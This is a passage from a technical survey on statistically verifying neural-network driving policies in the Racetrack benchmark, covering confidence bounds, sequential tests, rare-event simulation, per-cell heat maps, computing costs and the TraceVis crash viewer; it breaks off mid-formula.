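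Kueffner and colleagues give a version that is easy to compute. For a gambler who initially considers every crash probability equally likely, the wealth after k crashes in n runs is

M(q) = B(k + 1, n − k + 1) / (q^k (1 − q)^{n−k}),

where B with two arguments is the beta function. With κ = 0.05 and a target half-width of 0.01, this sequence stops after roughly 1,700 runs if the crash probability is 0.01, but it takes about 11,700 at 0.0784 and 40,000 at 0.5. It is thus a good choice for policies that rarely crash and a poor one for mediocre policies, where the 9,701 runs planned in advance are cheaper.

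The 2026 tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than its predecessors. They were compared on learning the unknown transition probabilities of an MDP and finding its best policy, so the result is not evidence of a similar saving when the policy is fixed and the program only counts crashes.

### Testing against a limit

Sometimes the only question is whether the crash probability is below a limit. A confidence interval can settle this if it lies entirely on one side of the limit. The *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, usually needs fewer runs and allows a check after every run.

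The analyst first chooses an *indifference region* around the limit, within which either answer is acceptable. For a limit of 0.1, it might run from 0.09 to 0.11. The program keeps a score that compares how well the two ends of the region fit the outcomes. Each crash adds ln(0.11/0.09), about 0.201, and each run without a crash subtracts ln(0.91/0.89), about 0.022. If the analyst allows a 0.05 probability of error in each direction, the program stops when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.94, and reports that the crash probability is too high. At −2.94 it stops and reports that the limit is met.

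A policy that never crashes passes after 133 runs. The braking car passes after about 620 on average, whereas estimating its crash probability to within 0.01 takes about 2,900. The test takes longest for a policy exactly at the limit, about 1,900 runs on average, because the score then has almost no tendency to rise or fall. Such a policy is about equally likely to pass or fail, and without an indifference region the test might not finish. Halving the width of the region roughly doubles the number of runs for the braking car and quadruples it for a policy at the limit.

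Budde and colleagues consider the test sound if the indifference region counts as part of the permitted error. If that region extends to 0.11, for example, the result "the crash probability is below 0.1" means only that it is below 0.11. The test also gives no usable estimate of the probability, so it suits a pass-or-fail check better than a comparison of two networks.

### What the tools do by default

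Budde and colleagues reviewed the methods that eleven tools use by default to estimate probabilities. Most of the problems they found arise when the user specifies the tolerance and lets the tool decide when to stop sampling.

| Tool | User gives the number of runs | User gives the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| C-SMC | Okamoto: sound | not offered |
| Cosmos | Clopper–Pearson: sound | repeated textbook interval: unsound |
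| FIG | Wilson, uncorrected: unsound | repeated Student's t: unsound |
| HYPEG | not offered | repeated Student's t: unsound |
| modes, before the review | Okamoto: sound | Chen: unproven |
| MultiVeSta | not offered | repeated textbook interval: unsound |
| Plasma Lab | Okamoto: sound | Okamoto: sound |
| PRISM | Student's t: unsound | repeated Student's t: unsound |
| SBIP | textbook interval: unsound | Okamoto: sound |
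| SMC Storm | not offered | Chen: unproven |
| UPPAAL SMC | Clopper–Pearson: sound | repeated Clopper–Pearson: unsound |

Student's t is the textbook interval with a slightly larger multiplier for small batches. Chen's method refines the Okamoto bound by stopping early when p is far from 0.5. It met the stated confidence in every calculation by Budde and colleagues, but nobody has proved that it always does. Only two of the ten tools that accept a tolerance use a proven method, and both use the inefficient Okamoto bound.

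The table describes defaults in 2024, and users can often select another method. modes has since changed, and from version 3.1.281 onwards it uses Clopper–Pearson in both settings. The textbook interval is nearly right for thousands of runs and a crash probability of 0.3, but the reported confidence can be badly wrong for a few hundred runs of a policy that seldom crashes.

### Crashes too rare to appear

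If none of 18,445 runs crashes, the Okamoto bound gives only an estimate of 0 with a tolerance of 0.01. An exact calculation gives a tighter bound. The probability that a policy with crash probability p completes n runs without a crash is (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. With 95% confidence, the crash probability is therefore at most about 1.6 in 10,000. This bound is one-sided, with the whole 5% error probability on the upper end.

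Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a crash. At 1 to 4 milliseconds per query and 20 to 30 moves per run, the network queries alone would take between 17 and 100 hours on a single core, for a single start state. If one run crashes, the same bound requires about 4.7 million runs. The analyst can't add the other 1.7 million after seeing the crash, because the number of runs would then depend on the outcomes again. These figures only give an upper limit, and estimating a crash probability of one in a million to within 10% of its value takes about 384 million runs.

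*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) gives failure probabilities between 10⁻³ and 10⁻²⁰ as typical of highly reliable systems. It notes that probabilistic model checking has no particular difficulty with such probabilities, because it solves equations instead of simulating runs until a failure occurs. When the state space is too large for this, the two families of simulation methods for rare events are *importance sampling* and *importance splitting*.

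Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for the change. For example, a program might simulate the braking car with a noise of 0.2 when the real noise is 0.01. It then gives each run that crashes a weight of (0.01/0.2)^f · (0.99/0.8)^s, where f and s are the numbers of failed and successful brakings in that run, and gives every other run a weight of 0. The average weight estimates the real crash probability. This method requires a program that can read and change the model's probabilities, which a formal model permits and many simulators do not.

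### Importance splitting

Importance splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps and restarts runs from intermediate states, without changing the probabilities. The braking car with a noise of 0.01 is a convenient example because its crash probability is still easy to calculate. This probability is about 0.0002, so 10,000 ordinary runs contain about two crashes.

The analyst first chooses an *importance function*, which assigns a higher number to a run the closer it has come to a failure. For the braking car this can be the number of failed brakings so far, since every crash requires at least two. The program then proceeds as follows:

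1. It starts 10,000 runs at the initial state and ends each one when a braking fails or the car stops. In about 199 runs a braking fails, a fraction of 0.0199. The program saves the complete state of each of these runs.
2. It starts another 10,000 runs, each from one of the saved states chosen at random, with new random numbers. It continues them until the car crashes or stops. About 100 of them crash, a fraction of 0.01.
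3. It multiplies the two fractions, which gives an estimate of about 0.0002.

The standard error of this estimate is about 14% of its value. Based on the two counts, 199 and 100, it would be only 12% if all the saved states were equally dangerous, but nearly all the crashes come from the 100 or so runs in which the first braking failed, and that number also varies by chance. Ordinary simulation would need about 250,000 runs, yielding about 50 crashes, to reach the same precision. The saving in runs is greater for rarer failures, since the analyst can add more levels. If a failure with probability one in a million breaks down into six levels, and a tenth of the runs pass from each to the next, a few thousand runs per level are enough to observe it.

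To use splitting on a learned policy, the program must save and restore the complete state. This is easy with a JANI model, whose variables are the state, but the two standard Gymnasium functions that PyDSMC relies on are not enough. If the network has memory, as recurrent networks do, the program must copy that too. Some randomness must also remain after the restart. Noise provides it in Racetrack, but in a deterministic simulator with a deterministic policy, every copy of a saved state would repeat the same run.

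Choosing the importance function is harder. For Racetrack, the distance that would remain after braking is better than the distance to the nearest wall, because a car creeping along a wall is safe, while a car travelling at velocity 6 needs 15 cells to stop and may be unable to avoid a crash long before it gets near a wall. Even this function fails if the network drives well almost everywhere but chooses a disastrous acceleration in one particular cell, since nothing about the run indicates the danger until the car gets there. With a bad importance function, the estimate is still correct on average, but most batches miss the failure and give a value that is far too low, while a few give one that is far too high. The network's own Q-values might serve as an importance function, but they are least reliable in the states where the network makes mistakes.

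*Model Checking as Control* (2015) combined splitting and sampling for systems without an available model. The method first learns a hidden Markov model, a probabilistic model whose states are not directly observable, from one representative process of the system, and then derives the levels from it. The levels do not have to be designed by hand, but the method's efficiency depends on how well the learned model represents the system.

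The intervals described so far do not apply directly to a split estimate, because runs that descend from the same saved state are not independent. A common solution is to repeat the whole procedure many times and calculate an interval from the separate estimates. These estimates are not just zeros and ones, and with some methods they may have no useful upper limit. Budde and colleagues leave sound intervals for rare events to future work.

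### Average rewards and step counts

The return of a policy, or the number of steps it takes to reach the goal, is an average of values other than 0 and 1. If every value lies between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives

n ≥ (b − a)² · ln(2/κ) / (2ε²).

A return in Racetrack lies between −50 and 100, so estimating the average return to within 1 point takes about 41,500 runs. Estimating the average number of steps to within one step takes about 184 million runs, because each run can last up to 10,000 steps.

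Intervals based on the normal distribution need far fewer runs, but Budde and colleagues found that these intervals fail where rare outcomes dominate the average. In one of their Markov chains, the average reward is 1 and comes from a path that occurs about once in 1,000 runs. A batch of 500 runs misses this path with probability 0.61. All the observed rewards are then 0, so the interval has zero width. The measured coverage was 0.39 instead of the stated 0.95.

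Another experiment covered 44 combinations of models and properties from a standard benchmark collection, with 5,000 batches for each. None of the models was designed to make the method fail. At a stated confidence of 95%, the normal interval from 1,000 runs had significantly lower coverage in 10 cases, and was as low as 0.908. When the program repeatedly checked the interval and stopped once it was narrow enough, coverage was significantly too low in 16 cases, and was as low as 0.723.

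Their recommendation for a fixed number of runs is the *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality* (DKW). For any value x, let F(x) be the probability that a run gives at most x, and F̂(x) the observed fraction of such runs. With probability at least 1 − κ, the two differ by no more than

Δ = √(ln(2/κ) / (2n))

for all x at once. To get the lowest average compatible with the data, the program replaces the largest fraction Δ of the values by a. To get the highest, it replaces the smallest fraction Δ by b.

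Suppose 18,445 runs, enough for a Δ of 0.01, all take 25 steps. The DKW interval for the average then extends from 24.75 to 124.75 steps. Its upper end is this high because the method allows for 1% of runs circling until the limit of 10,000 steps. Hoeffding's interval would extend from 0 to 125. The DKW interval is never wider than Hoeffding's and is at best half as wide. In the 44 test cases, it was on average 1.72 times narrower.

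For properties without a step limit, there is no usable upper bound on the true average. Budde and colleagues prove that one exists in principle for finite Markov chains, but for an example with only five states the calculation involves paths of more than 10⁸ steps. For such properties, modes therefore reports only a lower bound, which approaches the true average as the number of runs grows.

### Quantiles and the worst runs

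An analyst may want to know something other than the average, such as a quantile. The *t-quantile* is the smallest value v such that a run gives at most v with probability at least t. If the 0.95-quantile of the step count is 40, then at least 95% of runs end within 40 steps. According to Budde and colleagues (2025), no SMC tool had previously computed anything but averages. They extended modes to compute quantiles and *conditional value-at-risk*, the average over the worst fraction t of runs, where low values count as bad.

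Because DKW covers the whole distribution, it gives intervals for all these quantities from the same runs without dividing κ among them. With 18,445 runs, the true 0.95-quantile lies between the observed 0.94- and 0.96-quantiles. This does not depend on the range of possible values, so it still holds if a few runs circle for thousands of steps. One test model, with 17 billion states, counts the draws needed to collect 15 different coupons. The interval for its 0.3-quantile was 9 to 11 draws with 100 runs and 10 to 11 with 1,000. More runs do not always narrow such an interval to a single value. If exactly half of the runs give 1 and the other half 2, the true 0.5-quantile is 1, but the upper end of the interval stays at 2 regardless of the number of runs.

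Conditional value-at-risk shows when a policy's high average return hides crashes that it makes up for with speed. Of the two hypothetical drivers compared earlier, the faster one had the higher average return. But over the worst tenth of each driver's runs, the faster driver averages −45.7 and the cautious one 67.6.

A batch contains the least information about the worst runs. DKW allows for a fraction Δ of runs having the lowest possible value, which is −50, the value of an immediate crash. With 18,445 runs, Δ is 1%. This shifts the lower end of the interval for the worst tenth of runs only moderately, but for the worst hundredth the lower end is always −50, regardless of the observed results. Reducing Δ to 0.5% takes 73,778 runs.

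## Mapping the results over every starting position

A policy that drives well from the start line may fail from a bend halfway round the track, and the analyst can only find this out by starting runs there too. In June 2020 Gros and colleagues started runs from every cell of their Racetrack maps. They drew the results as *heat maps*, in which the colour of each cell shows the estimated probability for runs that begin there. In their 2022 article, they also measured how much computing these maps take.

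### One analysis per cell

To make a heat map, a script places the car in each cell it can occupy, with velocity 0, and calls modes to estimate the crash or goal probability. It then colours the cell according to the estimate. Gros and colleagues used ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05 for every cell. In most of their experiments, the network had trained from random cells of the track.

*Lab Conditions for Research on Explainable Automated Decisions* (Baier, Christakis and colleagues, 2020) shows a track of 30 × 33 cells, of which about 550 are open. The Okamoto bound requires 18,445 runs per cell, so a map of this track takes about 10 million runs. Estimating the average over all start cells takes only 18,445 runs in total, if each run begins in a randomly chosen cell, but the map shows where the policy is weak.

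The number of runs in the published experiments differed from cell to cell, so modes must have stopped sampling earlier where nearly all runs ended the same way. Chen's method, the default in modes before the 2024 review of statistical methods, adapts the number of runs in this way. If it produced these maps, the stated confidence for each cell is plausible but unproven.

### Crash probabilities on three tracks

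Gros and colleagues mapped crash probabilities for the highest-return network on each of three tracks: Barto-small, Barto-big and Ring, where the car can reach the goal by an upper or a lower route. On Barto-small the crash probability was below 0.1 in most cells, which they describe as fairly safe. On the other two tracks it was above 0.5 over significant parts of the map, even at the noise level used in training.

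A high crash probability in a cell means that cars starting there are likely to crash at some point, perhaps on the other side of the track. To find where they crash, the analyst has to look at the runs themselves.

On all three tracks, the crash probability generally rose with the distance to the goal line. Some of this is unavoidable, because a car has more chances to crash on a longer drive. Suppose a car has a 2% chance of crashing on each move, wherever it is. Its probability of crashing is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.18, if it starts 10 moves from the goal, and about 0.45 if it starts 30 moves away. The colour can therefore change gradually along the track even if the policy drives equally well everywhere.

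Abrupt changes are more informative. If the goal probability is 0.95 just past a bend and 0.60 just before it, roughly 37% of the runs fail in the bend, since 0.60/0.95 is about 0.63. This is approximate because a car coming out of the bend is moving, whereas the 0.95 is for a car that starts from rest. On Barto-small, the crash probabilities were relatively high in the left turn before the goal. Cells further back had lower crash probabilities, so distance can't explain this, and the network probably handled that turn badly.

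A crash map makes a policy that never moves look perfect, so for their next experiments Gros and colleagues mapped the goal probability instead.

### A slippery road and the best possible driver

To test how a policy performs in worse conditions than it was trained in, Gros and colleagues took the network trained on Barto-big with 20% noise and, without retraining it, mapped its goal probability with 50% noise. The goal probabilities fell, but that alone does not show a flaw in the network, since a more slippery track is harder for any policy.

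This effect can be large. For the braking car from the first section, raising the noise from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the crash probability from 0.0784 to 0.4375, although the car's policy is still the best possible. An analyst who saw only the two probabilities might blame the policy for an increase caused entirely by the noise.

Gros and colleagues therefore made a third map, using the probabilistic model checker mcsta to calculate the highest goal probability that any policy could achieve with 50% noise. Even the best policy could not reach the goal with certainty. The network came close to the best values only near the goal line and was clearly worse on the rest of the track. They concluded that the network had failed the stress test, and that the analysts could relax the test or reject the network and ask for retraining.

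The gap between the two maps has several possible causes, and the experiment does not separate them. The best policy is calculated for 50% noise, whereas the network learned how much room to leave at 20%. The calculation also maximises only the probability of reaching the goal, so its policy can take as long as necessary, while the discount factor in training rewarded the network for arriving sooner. A map of a network trained at 50% noise would show how much better a network can do when it has experienced those conditions. A map of the best possible values at 20% would show how much of the original network's risk was avoidable.

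Probabilistic model checking can compute the exact optimum only if the model is small enough. The Modest Toolset can also sample many simple policies, evaluate each by simulation and keep the best one. *The Modest State of Learning, Sampling, and Verifying Strategies* (Hartmanns and Klauck) compares this approach with deep learning and probabilistic model checking, partly on Racetrack. If a sampled policy clearly outperforms the network in some cell, this shows that the network is not optimal there. If the search finds no such policy, a better one may still exist.

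### Weak areas that the training curve missed

A heat map revealed the drop on Barto-big described in the first section, where the goal probability in one area fell below 0.25 between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes. The network at 90,000 episodes had the highest return in training, so an engineer who selects networks by return would have chosen it.

The average can rise despite such a drop because the area is small. Suppose the goal probability on a track with 550 cells falls from 0.9 to 0.2 in 30 cells and rises by 0.05 in the other 520. The average still rises by about 0.01.

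This was one network on one track, so we cannot tell from it how often further training damages a policy locally. Some evidence suggests that the problem is not unusual. For their 2022 measurements, Gros and colleagues trained five networks for each of several map sizes. Even networks with similar returns differed in quality from place to place, and more so on the larger maps. In the last curve of the track, for example, one of two networks performed poorly over a whole strip of cells.

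If each estimate on two maps is within 0.01 of its true value, the difference between the maps in a given cell can be off by up to 0.02. The probability of a larger error in that cell is at most 0.1, instead of 0.05 for a single map. A fall of 0.015 in one cell could therefore be sampling error, but a fall to below 0.25 over an entire area is far too large for that.

The Ring experiment compared a network trained only from the start line with one trained from random cells anywhere on the track. The first network had not learned to drive in the upper part of the track. Gros and colleagues found that the car had happened to reach the goal for the first time by the lower route, and training then reinforced that route so strongly that the car no longer explored any other.

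Klauck reports that the network trained from the start line first reached the goal after about 17,000 episodes, and had never received a positive reward before then. The network with random starts reached the goal almost immediately because some of its starts were close to the goal. Its average return was also higher at the end of training, but this comparison is misleading because discounting reduces the reward less on shorter drives. Neither training curve showed that half of the possible routes were missing.

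*Tracking the Race* (Gros, 2021) reports that neural networks solved Racetrack from start states they had not visited in training. This generalisation failed in the upper part of Ring, so an analyst can't assume that a network will drive well in one area just because it does elsewhere.

The importance of such a weakness depends on where the car can end up. If the car always starts on the start line and takes the lower route, it may never enter the upper part, so its crash probability in use can be low despite a large weak area on the map. If other vehicles or an obstacle might force it onto the upper route, the weakness is serious. The map gives every cell the same prominence, however often the car visits it, so an analyst judging the practical risk should also record how often runs from the real start cells pass through each area.

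### Starting from rest

Every value on these maps is for a car that starts at rest. The policy then chooses its own speed, so the runs include fast driving, but no run starts with the car already moving. Starting speed can greatly change the crash probability. For the braking car at x = 2, the probability is 0 at velocity 0, which is the only value a heat map would show, but 0.04 at velocity 1 and 0.36 at velocity 2.

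A competent policy rarely stops in the middle of a track, so velocity 0 is also the least typical case there. A map can therefore show a high goal probability for a cell just before a sharp bend even though most cars that reach the cell in normal driving are going too fast to take the bend. The value for the start line does include these crashes, because runs from the start line pass through the cell at their actual speed, but the map doesn't show where the crashes happen.

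Checking every start velocity on a track with 550 open cells could take more than 1.2 billion runs. If each velocity component can range from −5 to 5, there are 121 velocities per cell and 66,550 start configurations, each requiring 18,445 runs. Many of these configurations are also irrelevant, either because the policy never reaches them or because no driver could avoid a crash from them. Recording the velocities at which the policy enters each cell and testing only the most common ones would take fewer runs. The visualisation tool TraceVis, described in the next section, lets an analyst change the start velocity and see the effect.

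More generally, a heat map divides the states of the model into groups and tests one member of each. Gros and colleagues call the choice of groups an open question and expect physical location to work in many cases. It works less well where location is only weakly related to risk. For a network that controls a chemical plant, temperature and pressure might be the natural axes. If ten variables all matter, a two-dimensional map has to fix eight of them, and the result may depend strongly on the values chosen.

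### The colour scale

Baier and colleagues print the scale for the goal-probability maps, which has eight colours and very uneven steps:

| Goal probability | Runs in 1,000 that fail to reach the goal |
|---|---|
| above 0.998 | fewer than 2 |
| above 0.99, up to 0.998 | 2 to 9 |
| above 0.97, up to 0.99 | 10 to 29 |
| above 0.9, up to 0.97 | 30 to 99 |
| above 0.75, up to 0.9 | 100 to 249 |
| above 0.5, up to 0.75 | 250 to 499 |
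| above 0.25, up to 0.5 | 500 to 749 |
| 0.25 or less | 750 or more |

The narrow steps at the top of the colour scale are useful for good policies, where the difference between 2 and 20 failures in 1,000 runs matters. An even scale with eight colours would show both in the same colour. But readers tend to judge the size of a change by how many colours it crosses. A fall from 0.999 to 0.98 crosses two boundaries, while a larger fall from 0.74 to 0.51 crosses none. The lowest colour includes both cells from which the car reaches the goal in a quarter of its runs and cells from which it never does.

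Some of the colour steps are also narrower than the tolerance. If the true goal probability of a cell is 0.99, any estimate between 0.98 and 1 is within the permitted error, so the cell can have any of the top three colours. With 18,445 runs, the typical error at 0.99 is about 0.0007, and most cells get the right colour. A program that stops early might use about 1,000 runs in such a cell. The typical error is then 0.003, and many cells near a boundary get the wrong colour.

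An analyst can avoid such errors by choosing colour steps at least as wide as the confidence interval, or by marking each cell whose interval crosses a boundary. For a safety assessment, it may be better to colour the cells by the upper end of the interval for the crash probability. A cell then looks safe only if there are enough runs to support this. All maps in a comparison should use the same scale. If the software fits the colours to the lowest and highest values of each map, a bad policy and a good one can look alike.

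### Errors across the whole map

The tolerance and the error probability apply to each cell separately. On a map with 500 cells and κ = 0.05, the expected number of cells that miss the tolerance is at most 25, whether or not the errors in different cells are independent. If they are independent and each cell misses with probability 0.05, the probability that all 500 are within the tolerance is 0.95⁵⁰⁰, which is less than one in 100 billion.

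The figure of 25 is an upper limit, and the actual number can be much lower. The Okamoto bound is loose, so a cell's estimate from 18,445 runs misses the tolerance with a probability of at most about 0.007, and the expected number of misses is about three. Methods that use fewer runs come closer to 25.

To make a statement about the whole map at once, the analyst can use the *Bonferroni correction*. It relies on the fact that the probability of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the individual error probabilities. If each of the 500 cells has an error probability of 0.05/500 = 0.0001, then all the estimates are within the tolerance with probability at least 0.95. The Okamoto bound then requires

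n ≥ ln(2/0.0001) / (2 · 0.01²) = 49,518

runs per cell instead of 18,445. The total rises from 9.2 million runs to 24.8 million. Planning with the Clopper–Pearson interval reduces the number per cell to about 38,000.

The number of cells appears only inside the logarithm, so the number of runs needed per cell grows slowly with the size of the map. With 13,750 cells, 27.5 times as many, the joint guarantee takes 66,089 runs per cell. The correction is also valid if the errors in different cells are related, for example because the script uses the same random seed in every cell. Sharing a seed is still a bad idea, because an unlucky sequence of random numbers could make a whole area look worse than it is.

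Another option is to keep the 18,445 runs per cell and accept a wider tolerance. Solving the same formula for ε gives a tolerance of 0.0164 that holds for all 500 cells at once with 95% confidence, compared with 0.01 for any single cell. This is accurate enough for most uses of a heat map. The formula requires the number of runs to be fixed in advance, so it does not apply to maps where the program stopped early in some cells.

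A joint guarantee matters little to someone looking for large weak areas, because a few cells with an error slightly above 0.01 would not change where those areas appear. But the claim that the crash probability is below 0.1 everywhere is false if even one cell reaches that limit. With the joint guarantee, the claim is justified if every estimate is at most 0.09. If only this limit matters, the sequential test from the previous section needs far fewer runs. With an indifference region from 0.09 to 0.11 and a probability of 0.0001 of wrongly passing a cell, a cell where no run crashes passes after about 415 runs, compared with 133 at the original error probability of 0.05.

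Picking out the worst cell introduces another error. Suppose all 500 cells have a true crash probability of 0.1, and the analyst simulates 1,000 runs in each. The highest estimate on the map will be about 0.13 and the lowest about 0.07, just by chance. An analyst who reports the worst cell with its estimate will exaggerate the risk there, and may start looking for a cause that does not exist. Simulating the cells that stand out again, with new random numbers, gives unbiased estimates for them, and a single cell that remains bad in the second batch is a real finding.

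### What the maps cost to compute

The computing time for a map depends strongly on how good the policy is. Gros and colleagues saved networks for Barto-big every 5,000 training episodes and measured the average computing time per cell. It was low for barely trained networks, rose as training went on and fell again for well-trained ones. Barely trained networks almost always crash, and do so quickly, while well-trained ones nearly always reach the goal. Networks between these stages have mixed outcomes, so they need more runs.

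The return is a poor guide to how much computation a network will take to analyse. In a second comparison, Gros and colleagues selected networks that achieved 20% and 50% of the maximum return. Those at 20% took much less computation than fully trained networks, while those at 50% took about as much on average but varied more. They concluded that the phase of training in which networks take a lot of computation to analyse is short and only loosely related to the return.

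The same pattern appears within a single map. On a version of Barto-big with three times as many cells in each direction, Gros and colleagues compared a good network with a bad one, cell by cell. Near the start line, the bad network was much quicker to analyse because it hardly ever reached the goal from there. In the first curve, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and the analysis could take ten times as long as for the good network, or longer. The difference then shrank towards the goal, except in the last curve, where the bad network often failed again.

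They also compared the learned network with a hand-written controller, which braked near walls and otherwise accelerated towards the goal. The hand-written controller needed more runs because its outcomes were more mixed. It took more risks, and its goal probability was moderately lower than that of the best networks. Gros and colleagues warn against reading too much into a comparison with one particular controller. But it does show that a neural network is not necessarily harder to analyse by sampling than ordinary code, because the number of runs depends on how the car drives.

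Larger maps take more computing time because they have more cells and each cell takes longer to check. The time per cell rises about linearly with the size of the map, as the first section described for models of up to almost 150 million states. Dividing each cell of Barto-big into 5 × 5 smaller ones also gives 25 times as many start positions, so the total time grows by 25 times the factor for a single cell. The number of runs per cell varied more between networks than between map sizes.

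The whole study of computing time took 158,377 processing hours on five virtual machines with eight virtual processor cores each. If the figure counts the hours of single cores, all 40 cores would have been busy for about 165 days. The study covered many networks and map sizes, so mapping the results for the original Barto-big alone takes far less time. The cells are independent tasks, so a cluster can process them in parallel. However, the networks were tiny, and Gros and colleagues had not yet measured the effect of larger ones. A larger network makes each query slower but does not by itself increase the number of runs.

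The simplest way to save computing time is to begin with a rough map. With a tolerance of 0.05, the Okamoto bound requires 738 runs per cell, a twenty-fifth of the number needed for 0.01. That many runs would have been enough to find the weak area on Barto-big and the missing route on Ring. The analyst can then run new, larger batches for the cells that matter, such as those close to a required limit.

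PyDSMC, the 2025 tool for Gymnasium simulators, can also limit the computing time directly. In one example, Gros and colleagues stop an evaluation after one hour, even if it hasn't reached the desired precision. Setting such a limit for every cell of a heat map makes the total computing time predictable. But the cells that reach the limit will mostly be those with mixed outcomes or long runs, so the estimates are least precise at the edges of the weak areas, where the policy changes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing.

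## How TraceVis shows crashes and the runs that lead to them

Gros, Groß and colleagues built an interactive three-dimensional viewer, described in *TraceVis* (2021), that shows where the car crashes on a Racetrack map and what it does beforehand. A heat map shows only which starting positions are dangerous. With the viewer, an analyst can pick one of these positions, see which walls the car hits from there, and open the runs that end in those crashes.

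### The data behind the pictures

TraceVis displays results that modes has computed in advance. Klauck extended modes and the Racetrack model to supply these results. According to Klauck, the team replaced the single crash property with one property for each cell where a run can end, for example "crashes at (12, 5)". The data contain estimates of P(p, v, q), the probability that a run starting at position p with velocity v ends at cell q. Adding up these values over all wall and boundary cells gives the crash probability for a given p and v.

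In the previous section's heat maps, the car always starts from rest. Here, both components of the start velocity range from −2 to 2, which gives 25 velocities per cell. The team excluded velocities that lead to a crash on the first move, and for Barto-big it used only 7 of the 25 to keep the computing time reasonable. This left 5,473 start configurations on Barto-small and 3,826 on Barto-big. The computation took 17 hours for Barto-small and 20 hours for Barto-big on 25 virtual machines with eight virtual processor cores each.

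modes also recorded the runs themselves. For every step, a trace contains the position, the velocity, the acceleration that the policy chose, and whether noise cancelled it. The largest file holds 18,270 traces with an average length of 44. All the traces for Barto-small take up 15.3 GB, about 12,000 times as much as the probabilities, so TraceVis reads a trace file only when the user selects its start configuration.

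Because the crashes are spread over many wall cells, most probabilities are small, and a tolerance of 0.01 is too coarse for them. If the car hits a wall cell in 0.5% of its runs, a true probability of 0 would still be within the tolerance. But about 90 of 18,000 runs end at that cell, and the typical error is only about 0.0005, so an exact interval calculated from these counts is much more informative than the general tolerance. It is also best to count all the final cells in the same batch of runs, because with a separate batch for each cell, errors of up to 0.01 at thirty wall cells could add up to 0.3 in the total crash probability.

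### Where the car starts and where it crashes

TraceVis draws each cell of the map as a box. Walls are red, the start line is green and the goal line is blue. The colour of each other box can show the crash probability for runs that start there, as on a heat map. The user can also raise the boxes according to the same value, which reveals differences too small to change the colour.

The start configuration selector is a yellow box with a bent arrow that represents the velocity. Users can move the selector by holding shift or control and dragging the mouse over the track, according to *TraceVis*, a web page by CPEC, the research centre behind the tool. Changing the arrow recolours the whole map for the new start velocity.

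The user can also select all velocities at once and colour each cell by the minimum crash probability, the maximum, or the difference between the two. For the braking car at x = 2, the minimum is 0, when it starts from rest, while the maximum and the difference are both 0.36. If the minimum is high, the policy does badly from that cell whatever the start velocity. A high maximum may only mean that no driver could have avoided the wall at one of the velocities. The maximum also tends to exaggerate the risk slightly, as picking out the worst cell of a heat map does.

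TraceVis shows where crashes happen with bars on the walls and on the boundary of the map. The height of a bar is the probability that a run from the selected start configuration crashes at that spot. Similar bars on the goal line show where successful runs finish. The bars can distinguish between start cells that would have the same colour on a heat map. If the crash probability is 0.3, for example, a single bar of 0.28 at the next bend suggests that the policy makes one particular mistake there, while thirty bars of 0.01 spread around the track look more like the ordinary risk of a long drive.

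With all velocities selected, each wall cell has several thin bars side by side. A bar's colour and position within the cell identify the start velocity.

### Three ways to draw the runs

After the user chooses a start configuration, TraceVis can draw the traces that begin there as tubes connecting the cells the car visited. A sphere marks the joint between two moves. It is green if the chosen acceleration took effect and red if noise cancelled it.

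In the *stacked* view, the traces lie on top of one another above the track. TraceVis sorts them by final cell and divides them into two main clusters, with successful runs in shades of blue and crashes in red to orange. Tominski, Schumann and colleagues had earlier stacked paths over a map in *Stacking Based Visualization of Trajectory Attribute Data* to show measurements along a route, such as radiation levels on the highway from Tokyo to Fukushima.

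TraceVis removes duplicate traces first, so the stack shows how many different paths there are but not how likely they are. In one of Klauck's examples, removing duplicates reduces 17,530 traces to 2,856. Duplicates are common because the policy always makes the same choice in the same state, so runs in which acceleration fails at the same steps are identical. With a noise of 0.2, about 11% of ten-move runs have no failed acceleration, and these all follow the same path. If 2,000 of the 2,856 remaining paths ended in a crash and each of these occurred only once, crashes would make up 70% of the stack but only 11% of the runs.

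The *spatial* view combines identical moves from all the traces into one arc, whose height and brightness show how often the move occurred. This makes the usual route easy to see. In Racetrack, an arc also shows speed, because the distance covered in one move equals the new velocity. An arc from (4, 7) to (7, 8) means that the car arrives with velocity (3, 1).

However, combining the moves hides which ones belong to the same trace. Suppose cars that enter a cell slowly get round the next bend, while cars that enter it fast hit the wall. The picture shows two arcs leading into the cell and two leading out, and a viewer could easily connect them into a route that no car took. The analyst has to return to the individual traces to find out which arcs belong together.

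The *space-time* view separates moves by time, with later moves drawn higher. A car that stops appears as a vertical line, and a car that circles passes over the same cells at increasing heights. The view can therefore help explain runs that reach the step limit, which the other two views show less clearly. It also separates fast runs from slow ones.

### Following a crash back to a decision

Klauck gives an example from Barto-small, where the heat map had shown relatively high crash probabilities in the turn before the goal. The analyst selects a cell just before the turn and displays the bars for all start velocities. The car generally has a high chance of reaching the goal, but at two start velocities it tends to cut the corner and crash, although neither points straight at a wall. A map for cars that start from rest could not have shown this.

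So far, the analyst has relied on estimated probabilities, each based on a batch of runs. To explain a crash, the analyst looks at individual traces, usually only a few. Klauck describes one in which the car starts in a narrow gap between two walls, moving to the left and away from the goal. It would be safest to brake until the sideways velocity is 0 and then accelerate towards the goal. Instead, the network accelerates too much to the right, into a curve that would only just miss the right-hand wall even if every acceleration worked. Some accelerations fail, as red spheres along the trace show, and the car crashes.

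This suggests that the network leaves no room for failed accelerations, but one trace is weak evidence. Successful runs contain red spheres too. With a noise of 0.2, about 89% of all ten-move runs have at least one failure. The analyst should therefore compare how often accelerations fail during this turn in crashing runs and in successful ones. The trace files record every failure, so a short script can count them. An analyst who inspects traces by eye instead should choose them at random. If 20 randomly chosen crashes from the same start all show the same pattern, the analyst can be 95% confident that at least 86% of all crashes from that start show it.

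Another test is to repeat the simulation from the same start configuration without noise. One simulation is enough, because the policy makes no random choices and so only one run is possible without noise. If the car still crashes, failed accelerations cannot be the whole explanation. If it reaches the goal, the hypothesis is still possible, but this does not show that the network made a mistake, since even the best policy may crash when accelerations fail.

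The analyst can also use the estimated probabilities to check whether a different decision would have been safer. Let C(p, v) be the estimated crash probability from position p with velocity v, and let η be the noise. If the car uses the acceleration a for one move and the network then takes over again, the crash probability is

(1 − η) · C(p + v + a, v + a) + η · C(p + v, v),

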